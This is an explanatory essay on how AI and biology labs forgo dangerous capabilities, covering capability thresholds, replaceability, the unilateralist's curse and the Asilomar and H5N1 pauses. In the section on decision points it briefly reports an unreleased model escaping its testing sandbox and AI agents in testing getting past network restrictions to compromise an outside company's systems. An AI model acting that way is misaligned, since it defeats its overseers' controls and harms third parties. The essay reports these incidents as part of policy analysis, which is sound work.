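# How research labs decide not to pursue a capability they could build

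## What it means to forgo a capability, and how to tell whether the decision held

A research lab forgoes a capability when it decides not to build, finish, release or publish something it could produce, because it judges the thing too dangerous. Biologists have made such decisions about their own experiments since the 1970s. More recently, companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have had to make them too. Much of this work is dual-use research, meaning its results can be used for both good and harm, so a lab that forgoes it nearly always gives up something useful.

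On 5 December 2026, for instance, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies had informed the US government, limited who could see the findings and kept their methods unpublished. The findings could help defenders decide which systems to replace first or help attackers break in. Because the labs had already made the discovery, they could only forgo publishing their methods.

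Researchers classify these choices differently. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, call a decision not to build a proposed system "non-development" and a decision to stop building or using one "abandonment". Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), uses "restraint" to mean indefinitely holding off on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. Forgoing a capability is broader than restraint because it includes six-week delays and unpublished methods, but narrower than abandonment because it excludes projects that ended because of bad data.

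### The points at which a lab can decline

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (staff use it) and external deployment (customers do). The opportunities to say no are somewhat finer than that. From earliest to latest:

1. Not researching the idea. The physicist Edward Teller's plans for a 10-gigaton nuclear weapon, some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, stayed on the drawing board, as Maas recounts in the Verfassungsblog essay.
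2. Leaving the ability out of a model. The lab builds the model but omits whatever would teach it one dangerous skill, most directly through data exclusion, which means keeping the relevant material out of training. Ordinary software firms do something similar with features: HireVue, which sells tools for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm and kept the rest.
3. Stopping work under way. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which the company was testing it, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported.
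4. Keeping a finished system inside. The lab's own staff may go on using it.
5. Giving the system to selected users, or restricted access. Anthropic confined Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, to a group of companies and organizations that maintain critical software, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* describes the arrangement.
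6. Withholding the method. The world learns that something is possible, and perhaps that it has happened, without learning how.

If a lab decides early enough that nobody runs the experiment, there is nothing to steal or leak, whereas a lab that only declines to publish still has the working method and staff who know it. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments rather than labs, argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, containing it means monitoring even small clusters of chips that could run it, and that never training the model would be far cheaper. On a smaller scale, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders were harmed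 without OpenAI having to release anything. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

But the earlier a lab refuses a capability, the less it knows about what it is refusing. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives an example from geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Opponents object to experiments partly because nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but its safety remains unproven partly because they have blocked even small experiments. A refusal at the idea stage can sustain itself in the same way, whether or not it was right.

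### Things that resemble a refusal

Some labs decline to build systems they could not have built anyway. Chappidi and Singh looked at 91 publicly documented cases of abandoned AI systems and found that ethical concerns contributed to 81 of them. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 17 cases, and ethics figured in only 3. Five of the 17 were projects that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped. The practitioners most often blamed development problems, such as unusable data or weak performance. Most of these systems were modest ones, such as fraud detectors and chatbots, so the proportions may not hold at frontier labs. Still, the gap between the two samples is a reason to be careful with any public account of why a project ended.

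The opposite mistake is also common. Maas argues that when a state gave up a promising weapon because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that the weapon was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Any claim about whether a state or lab could have built something therefore needs evidence.

A lab may also decline something it did not much want to sell. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* excludes such cases. It collects only those in which the actor expected substantial value from a technology and passed it up over harms that would not directly fall on the actor. Clear cases have been hard to find. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, worth billions or trillions of dollars to society. But it is unclear whether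 Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by being faster, and AI Impacts calls this kind of uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. The definition is also probably too strict for companies. A lab whose model helps with an attack can expect lawsuits and lost customers, so hardly any corporate refusal rests purely on harm to others.

In AI, forgoing a capability is most often confused with adding safeguards. Large AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, which are specified levels of ability that trigger duties the company set for itself once a model reaches them. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility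 Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the thresholds at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trigger stronger security and deployment controls. A company can therefore meet its commitment by adding those controls and releasing the model, without forgoing any capability.

Meta's framework distinguishes safeguarding a capability from forgoing it more plainly than most. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarizes the framework as allowing release with suitable protections when risk is "moderate", ruling out release when it is "high", and requiring development to stop when it is "critical". Only "high" and "critical" call for a refusal. The same distinction applies to technical measures. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is a safeguard because the model keeps the ability, while a model that never learned the skill reflects a decision to forgo it.

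Unlike a threshold, a red line is something a lab has said in advance it will not build, do or allow. Anthropic drew two for military customers, against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

### Why labs find it hard

A lab that refuses to build a capability knows that someone else may build it, and it has usually spent the money by the time the question comes up. Anthropic's computing agreements alone came to as much as $517 billion over the eleven months to August 2026, according to an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Many of those commitments run for years, and the payments come due whether or not there is a new model to sell. Employees at frontier companies told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

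A refusal that works is also hard to credit. A release that goes wrong has victims, but after a successful refusal nothing happens, just as nothing would have happened if the danger had been imaginary. Regulators have reason to be cautious because, as AI Impacts observes, they are blamed for approving something harmful and get little credit for approving something good. Companies mostly have the opposite incentive, since their accounts include revenue from a product but not an attack that never took place.

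Refusals are also poorly documented. Fewer than 5% of the entries in the incident database that Chappidi and Singh searched involved an abandoned system, and 85% of the abandoned systems they analyzed had already been in use. Projects that a lab quietly turned down at the proposal stage barely appear, so most known cases are late refusals.

### A test for whether a decision held

Four questions separate the cases that matter:

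1. Was the capability in reach?
2. Did the lab abstain until its own stated condition was met?
3. Did abstaining cost it anything?
4. Did others supply the capability anyway?

Northgate, an invented lab, has a new language model that can identify the author of an anonymous text from its style. In tests it picks the right writer out of ten thousand candidates 80% of the time. Police forces would want this capability, and so would any government hunting a whistleblower. Northgate's directors announce that they will not sell or publish it until free software can disguise a writer's style well enough to push the success rate below 5%, as measured by an outside laboratory. They turn down a customer offering $4 million a year. After eleven months a competitor releases the same capability, but Northgate continues to withhold its own. In month fourteen the disguising software passes the outside test,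 and Northgate starts selling the capability.

The test results prove that the capability was in reach. Evidence is rarely this direct when a lab stops early, and the best substitute is often that someone else has built the same capability. In the cryptography case, two companies found weaknesses separately, which leaves little doubt that a leading lab could make such findings.

Northgate also abstained until its condition was met, so the decision held. If it had started selling in month twelve and cited the competitor as its reason, the decision would not have held, even if the directors were right that abstaining no longer protected anybody. A decision holds if it lasts as long as the lab's own standard requires, so even a foolish refusal can hold. Lifting a refusal is not in itself a failure. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that even a well-run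 slowdown delays real benefits, and that a very high fixed standard for resuming can do harm if it ignores what is lost with each further year of waiting.

Whether a decision held depends a good deal on how the lab wrote the condition. Had Northgate added "or until a competitor offers it", the sale in month twelve would have counted as keeping its word. Vague conditions are worse, because nobody can say when a lab has met them. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask that any claim of control come with a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would put off pretraining its next model, the long first phase of training, from November to January. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the delay would last at least six weeks and serve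 mainly to improve security and alignment. Anyone can check whether the delay lasts six weeks, but it is harder to check whether security has improved enough unless the company says how much is enough. The delay is still in effect, so we can say only that the decision has held so far.

Checking whether a decision held also means looking for partial returns. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. Chappidi and Singh left out many such cases because the system had not really been abandoned. Several of the practitioners they surveyed expected to revisit a dropped project once they had more time or staff.

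Northgate lost about $4.7 million in fees over fourteen months. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a lab that is ahead uses its advantage for safety work without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", where it accepts that it will fall behind. Northgate burned its lead for eleven months and then fell behind for three, and the last three are better evidence of its resolve. Losses are harder to measure for real labs. OpenAI says its 2026 pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), though a company has reason to say so. Reason suspects that limiting Mythos Preview partly served Anthropic's own interests by improving its image and slowing down imitators. The restriction could still be sincere, but a refusal that also benefits a lab is weak evidence that the lab would refuse when doing so went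 against its interests.

The decision held at Northgate, but it did not keep the capability out of the world, because a competitor supplied it after eleven months, an interval known as the replication lag. During those months nobody could purchase the tool, and other people could work on the disguise. Sometimes such a delay is the whole aim. Anthropic and OpenAI's silence, for example, works if attackers take longer than defenders do. Both companies acknowledged that American labs are not the only ones doing research, and both are hurrying to move their own systems to newer cryptographic standards in the first half of 2027.

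### Four mechanisms

Labs and governments have relied on several main mechanisms to make refusals hold. Writing limits in advance, as thresholds or red lines, settles when to stop before there is a finished product to argue over, much as stock exchanges decide beforehand what price movement will halt trading. Giving a review board or a single officer real authority makes it clear who can stop the work; before a rocket launch, one "no-go" from any station is enough. Labs and governments can also withhold publication at the last decision point, when the knowledge already exists.

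Biology has the longest experience of forgoing capabilities, through government review of dangerous experiments and through moratoriums, which are agreed halts to a line of research for a set time or until a condition is met. In medicine, outside review can be strict enough to hold back research that might save lives. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve experiments on people, enforce the ethical objections to human challenge trials. No such trial of a Covid vaccine took place until several vaccines had passed conventional tests and won approval. AI Impacts estimates that earlier trials might have saved many thousands of lives.

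## Weighing a refusal when others could build the same thing

A lab that judges a capability too dangerous still has to ask whether refusing to build it would change anything. If a competitor is about to build the same thing, a refusal may only change who builds it first, and if the competitor is more careless, refusing could make matters worse. This is the replaceability argument, and Anthropic's rules include a careful version of it.

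Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It withdrew that promise in the third version, which took effect in February 2026. It reasons that society bears the combined risk from every developer's models. If a careful developer pauses to put protections in place while others go on training and releasing models without them, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic therefore says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide safety recommendations on its own, though it has made some commitments that depend on competitors doing the same.

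This version is strong because it holds even if Anthropic is not especially virtuous and its competitors are not reckless. It assumes only that a pause would give influence to somebody with weaker protections. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Many insiders describe the same pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). In their statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), they described every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition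 pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would do them too much harm. These accounts are good evidence that refusing is hard, but whether it is also pointless depends on further assumptions.

### Where the argument can fail

One assumption is that the rival will actually build the capability. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and by confiding in colleagues he set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recount in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). A lab that points to a competitor's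 plans is also making a forecast, and could overestimate the competitor as Rotblat did the Germans.

Another assumption is that the rival would handle the capability worse. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, observes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that each American company says it must build the technology first because only it will deploy it morally. They cannot all be right, and Bengio also argues that none of them is prepared to build such AI safely, in which case it matters less which one builds it first.

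The rival's release date also depends partly on what the leader does, though the argument treats it as fixed. Followers learn from a release that something is possible, and they can train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". If distillation is happening on that scale, Anthropic's own releases shorten the time its competitors need. A lab that declines to go first may therefore slow its followers too.

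Even if a rival catches up, defenders can use the time it takes to replicate the capability to prepare, provided someone tells them what to prepare for.

A public refusal can start a norm. AI Impacts' work on geoengineering gives an example. Climate scientists treated research on cooling the planet as taboo for years, although AI Impacts puts the possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. So a norm can hold back a whole field, and a few prestigious people can strongly influence whether the norm survives. A leading AI lab might have similar influence. But AI Impacts doubts that a taboo would work as well in AI, which already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it. A norm seems more likely to catch on for a narrow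 new capability that few people depend on yet.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom and colleagues show that a dangerous project can go ahead even if every lab is careful and wants only the common good, as long as each can act alone and sometimes misjudges. They call this the unilateralist's curse. For instance, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and it took only one of them to do it, whatever the others thought. Thomas Austin, a grazier, believed that a few rabbits would do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

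The idea comes from auctions, where the winner tends to overpay. As Armstrong explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016), every other bidder thought the item was worth less than the winner did. If bidders' estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, and the more bidders there are, the further off it is likely to be.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of a project with random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is harmful, each agent has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that all of them abstain is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

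If five labs each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that all five get it right is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The chance that at least one builds it is therefore about 67%. With ten labs it would be 89%. To get the risk from five labs down to 20%, each lab would have to cut its error rate to about 4.4%.

These numbers also give a rough idea of how replaceable a lab is. If one of the five refuses whatever its own estimate, the chance that at least one of the other four builds the project is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. A promise to refuse therefore lowers the overall risk only from 67% to 59%, because the lab would probably have judged the project correctly anyway. Refusing matters more if the lab would otherwise have gone ahead. The project would then have been certain to happen, and refusing leaves a 41% chance that nobody builds it. But the other labs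 may reconsider. If all four reassessed the project twice, with fresh, independent errors each time, the chance that none ever built it would fall to 7%, so over a long enough period a lone refusal mostly delays the project.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy:

- **Talking.** Labs can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not produce agreement, and sometimes the information is itself the dangerous thing.
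- **Discounting.** A lab can ask what the project would be worth if its own estimate turned out to be the most optimistic of all, much as a sensible bidder bids below their own valuation. In an example where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two agents should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four agents only on estimates above 1.
- **Deferring.** A lab can keep its opinion but let the group decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Letting one arbitrary lab decide for all five would bring the risk down from 67% to 20%. Under a majority vote, three labs would have to be wrong at once, and the risk would be about 6%.

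Discounting has the advantage that a lab can do it without contacting anyone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues on these grounds that the curse applies only to agents who ignore their own fallibility. That is right in theory, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation.

Voting is also difficult because someone has to decide who votes. If the voters are the labs able to build the project, they will lean towards optimism, because anyone who thought it a bad idea years ago and never developed the ability is excluded. A company can also become more optimistic when worried employees leave. This is a drawback of Bengio's advice that safety-minded staff leave, although he thinks they can do more good elsewhere. National law can stop companies within one country from acting alone, but the country most optimistic about the project is the most likely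 to allow it.

The 67% figure depends on the labs erring independently, which they probably do not. Frontier labs read the same papers, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrong go-ahead would be 20%, as for a single lab. If they shared a verdict half the time and judged independently the rest of the time, it would be about 44%. Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also weaken the remedies, because five labs with the same blind spot gain nothing from a vote. The assumption that every lab acts for the common good, by contrast, understates the risk. If commercial pressure raised each lab's error rate from 20% to 30%, the independent figure would rise from 67% to 83%.

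Another objection is that much of what we now regard as progress came from mavericks. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was, though most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede this point, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes it up. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a bias towards acting alone did some good because scholars used to be too deferential. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so they may no longer need that bias.

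### What a short delay is worth

If a lone refusal mostly delays a capability, the lab has to compare the value of the delay with the benefits it gives up by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing the capability causes 10 units of harm a month and holding it back forgoes 3 units of benefit a month. The lab plans to wait four months. A rival releases an equivalent after *L* months, and from then on the harm happens anyway.

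A fixed four-month delay loses 4 × 3 = 12 units whatever the rival does. It prevents 10 units of harm a month until the rival releases, after *L* months, or the four months end, whichever comes first. The net gain is therefore 10 × min(*L*, 4) − 12, which is positive only if *L* is more than 1.2 months. If the lab instead stops waiting as soon as the rival releases, it gains 10 − 3 = 7 units for every month the delay lasts.

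| Rival releases after | Fixed four-month delay | Delay that ends when the rival releases |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 month | −2 | 7 |
| 2 months | 8 | 14 |
| 3 months | 18 | 21 |
| 4 months or more | 28 | 28 |

The flexible delay does at least as well in every row and never loses. But the calculation leaves out a lot, including the harm a second release may add. If the lab's own release would add more than 3 units of harm a month, it is worth continuing to wait after the rival has released.

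Defenders may also use the time to reduce later harm. If a one-month head start let them reduce it by 1 unit a month for a year, that would add 12 units of benefit, and the fixed delay with a one-month lag would go from a loss of 2 units to a gain of 10. But if nobody uses the time, the lab has only postponed the harm, and counting a postponed month of harm as a prevented one overstates the benefit.

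The calculation's biggest omission is the rival's response. A lab that announces a fixed four-month delay tells its competitor how long it will stay out of the market, which gives the competitor a reason to hurry. If the competitor moves its release from month three to month one, the lab's gain of 18 becomes a loss of 2. The lab could reduce much of the advantage of hurrying by promising to release as soon as the competitor does. But if every lab makes this promise, the wait lasts only until the least cautious one releases, which brings back the unilateralist's curse. A lab that always follows its competitors is also unlikely to start a norm.

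*L* is also hard to know in advance. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The plausible range for each halving is 5 to 14 months, and progress might slow during a pause or speed up if AI does the research. The gap between two frontier labs with similar resources could be much shorter.

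### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith's basic case for restraint is that making AI safe takes time. If developers do not have enough time at each stage, they may lose control of the systems they build, and humanity could die out as a result. He thinks anyone who accepts that this scenario is realistic but rules out slowing down has no plan for surviving it.

Carlsmith thinks people exaggerate how bad the incentives are. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Carlsmith gives a counterexample in which two countries could race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. Each country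 is therefore safer holding back if the other does too.

If the other side is rushing, you have a strong reason to rush too. If it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If you score extinction as 0 and a future in which your side wins as 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5. When both sides go slowly, you have a 90% chance of a shared future, so rushing is better only if you value that future at less than about 0.56. Many people would value it more, and then neither side gains by rushing while the other holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which two hunters who trust each other can catch a stag, but each will settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave.

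In a stag hunt, if each side announces that the other is bound to defect, both will. This is a problem for the replaceability argument, since a lab that repeats it in public gives its rivals a reason to race. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, on the "atmosphere of almost resignation" among staff who have accepted that the race is happening. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from AI Impacts, likewise objects to people dismissing a slowdown before they have thought about it. Still, the stag hunt requires players who believe in the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that someone who thinks the risk is imaginary will race whatever anyone else does.

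Carlsmith reports a 2026 analysis by Nick Bostrom of how long a slowdown would be worthwhile, considering only people alive today. Safe superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, and some of them die each year it is delayed. Bostrom concludes that even a perfectly run slowdown should generally last a few years at most. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and is more favorable to delay. He puts the background risk of death at about 0.75% a year for an individual, and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year for civilization. Based on those figures, the minimum reduction in AI risk that would justify another year of waiting is somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He expects the first few years of delay to easily exceed that minimum. Later years might not, because researchers would already have done the easiest safety work.

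Carlsmith's main worries are practical. A single lab can slow down without anyone's permission, but if it is ahead, it can do so only until its rivals catch up. If it falls behind, the others still pose the same risk. Slowing every lab down avoids this problem but creates others. He is fairly hopeful about regulation within one country, but much less hopeful about agreements between rivals such as the United States and China. Inspectors can find large data centers, but they would struggle to find a small team secretly improving algorithms. To approve a new system, they would also need to see technical secrets that its owners would not want a rival power to learn.

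Slowing AI development could have some severe drawbacks. An international body or dominant country strong enough to stop everyone else might abuse that power. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. A long pause would also leave the world exposed to dangers that safe AI might have reduced, such as engineered pandemics. Carlsmith still favors serious work on developing the ability to slow down, and he thinks international limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years. These problems mostly arise from making others stop. A lab that gives up a capability on its own is unlikely to concentrate power, although it may still lose ground to someone worse.

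### What abandoned technologies show

States sometimes abandon technologies despite competition. Maas, in Verfassungsblog, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, and reports that they gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. Maas concludes that states have shown more restraint than one would expect if they simply pursued their interests, and more than people at the time often expected. They may have shown even more, since nobody can count the abandoned projects that left no public record.

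But many of these decisions had little to do with danger. Some resulted from cost, political infighting or diplomatic bargaining. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Such cases show that a feasible technology can go unbuilt for a long time, but not that the risk of hurting other people can stop a lab from building something it badly wants.

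Nuclear power is closer to a real test, because the benefits were large and the objections were mostly about safety. AI Impacts finds that regulation raised the cost of building American plants about tenfold. Companies then built fewer plants and learned less about building them cheaply and safely, which kept the technology uncompetitive. Restricting the use of nuclear power therefore also slowed its development. The same might happen with AI if labs could not learn from customers, though AI Impacts is unsure how much they need to. As with the Covid vaccine trials, it is unclear how much of the lost value any one company could have captured.

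Most of Maas's examples involve governments, and those from AI Impacts involve whole industries or research fields, so they are better evidence about norms and laws than about a single company holding back while several others proceed. Maas notes that restraint by one party has tended to be easier when a technology took a long time to build, earned nothing during development and belonged to a single institution. Frontier AI earns money at every stage, and several companies are building it.

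AI Impacts adds that nuclear power and AI differ in how much failure the world can tolerate. Two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that most builders follow removes most of the risk. But if one AI system could endanger everyone, a rule that most labs follow would not be enough.

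## Halts that biologists called themselves: recombinant DNA, bird flu and mirror life

Biologists' decisions are closer to a lab's own refusal than the decisions of governments or whole industries are. Three times since 1974, the researchers best placed to pursue a dangerous line of research have publicly agreed to hold off.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put a monkey virus's DNA into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumors in rodents, and he shelved the experiment after colleagues objected. In 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the US National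 Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and Berg chaired its committee.

In July 1974 the committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Experiments with other animal DNA could continue, though the committee said nobody should undertake them lightly. Two of the eleven signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique.

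The halt was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. The letter's signatories also asked for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that they had few data and that the risk was potential, not demonstrated. They accepted that the halt would delay some worthwhile experiments and perhaps end others.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed it and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* finds a precedent in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Berg's committee went further by asking scientists not to do the experiments at all.

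Any lab that had mastered the technique could have broken the halt, but few labs had, and their leaders mostly knew one another. In the United States, these labs also depended heavily on one funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which the letter asked to write guidelines. A scientist who ignored the letter would have risked a grant and a reputation for a few months' lead. Because a meeting was due soon, waiting meant only a short delay, and most of the field's work could continue in the meantime.

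About 150 scientists and some lawyers attended the meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. They replaced the halt with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says that each level of estimated risk should have "a commensurate scale of containment". For example, an experiment that needed large volumes of bacteria would need stricter precautions than the same experiment with small volumes. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed room, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria that could hardly multiply outside the lab. The scientists expected their first estimates of risk to be intuitive and to improve with experience.

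NIH turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, three of biological containment and a ban on a few experiments. The guidelines bound only researchers who took NIH money. NIH relaxed them over the following years as the feared hazards failed to appear. The revised guidelines are still the main basis of US biosafety oversight, according to the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026).

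The 1974 halt does well on the four-question test. The experiments were within reach, since several groups were already planning such work. The halt delayed them by about seven months, and longer for the riskiest experiments, which the Asilomar statement continued to put off. Nobody else is known to have done the deferred work in the meantime. The halt also held, but partly because the condition for ending it was easy to meet. Under the letter's last paragraph, scientists only had to make "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and reach "some resolution" of the open questions. By February 1975 they had little new evidence about the hazards and had not yet built the weakened bacteria that the new rules relied on.

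The lack of anything to sell also helped the 1974 halt hold. The *Summary Statement* notes that the technique had no practical application yet. In April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to make drugs with it. The following year a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the gene for rat insulin, broke the NIH rules by using a piece of carrier DNA before NIH had certified it. This was a single breach of the later guidelines, not of the 1974 halt, but it happened when researchers were competing and had a product in view.

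Critics of Asilomar say that the scientists framed the question too narrowly. They discussed how to do the experiments safely but never whether to do them at all, and the organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy, argued that this turned a social decision into a technical one that only molecular biologists were qualified to make. The public soon objected, and in the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT. It lifted the halt only after a board of local citizens, including Krimsky, had reviewed them. The organizers' defense is that they could answer a narrow question in four days, which may well be why they reached agreement.

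### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread that way easily. Their work became the best-known example of gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties.

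People outside the two labs raised most of the alarm, and only after the labs had finished the experiments and written them up. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board, whose advice was not binding, recommended that the teams and the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, publish the general findings but leave out the methods and the details that would let others repeat the work.

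The board argued that a mistake would be irreversible, because nobody could withdraw the recipe once it was public, and the next person to follow it might have a less safe lab or intend harm. Opponents answered that health agencies needed to know which mutations to look for in wild viruses, particularly in the Asian countries where H5N1 was common in poultry. They also doubted that redaction would work, because Fouchier had already described the results at a conference and virologists knew the techniques.

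The journals were prepared to redact the papers if researchers with a legitimate need could still get the details. The plan failed mainly because nobody managed to set up a system for deciding who qualified. In February 2012, a meeting at the World Health Organization, made up largely of flu researchers and public health officials, favored publishing the papers in full after a delay.

In March the board looked at revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The majority also gave more weight to the value of the mutations for surveillance, and judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted with the minority, complained afterwards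 that the meeting had been set up to produce this result. The Dutch government still insisted that sending Fouchier's paper abroad required an export license. It granted one in April, and both papers were in print by the end of June.

On 20 January 2012, during this dispute, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day pause in a letter to *Science* and *Nature*. They would not make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the viruses already shown to spread between ferrets, but they would keep studying strains found in nature. They said the pause would give scientists time to explain the benefits of the work and governments time to review their policies.

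The bird flu pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted just over a year. In January 2013, 40 researchers declared it over in countries that had settled the conditions for such work. They asked scientists in the United States, and those working elsewhere with US funding, to wait until the US government finished its rules, which it did the next month.

Both teams already had the capability. The researchers extended the pause well past its original end date and lifted it country by country as its stated purpose was met, but they had set that condition themselves and judged when it had been met. Fouchier and Kawaoka gave up little, since they lost a year of follow-up work but still published their papers in two of the most prestigious journals in science. The methods were published in full about halfway through the pause, so after that any suitably equipped lab could read how to do the experiments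 the researchers were still abstaining from.

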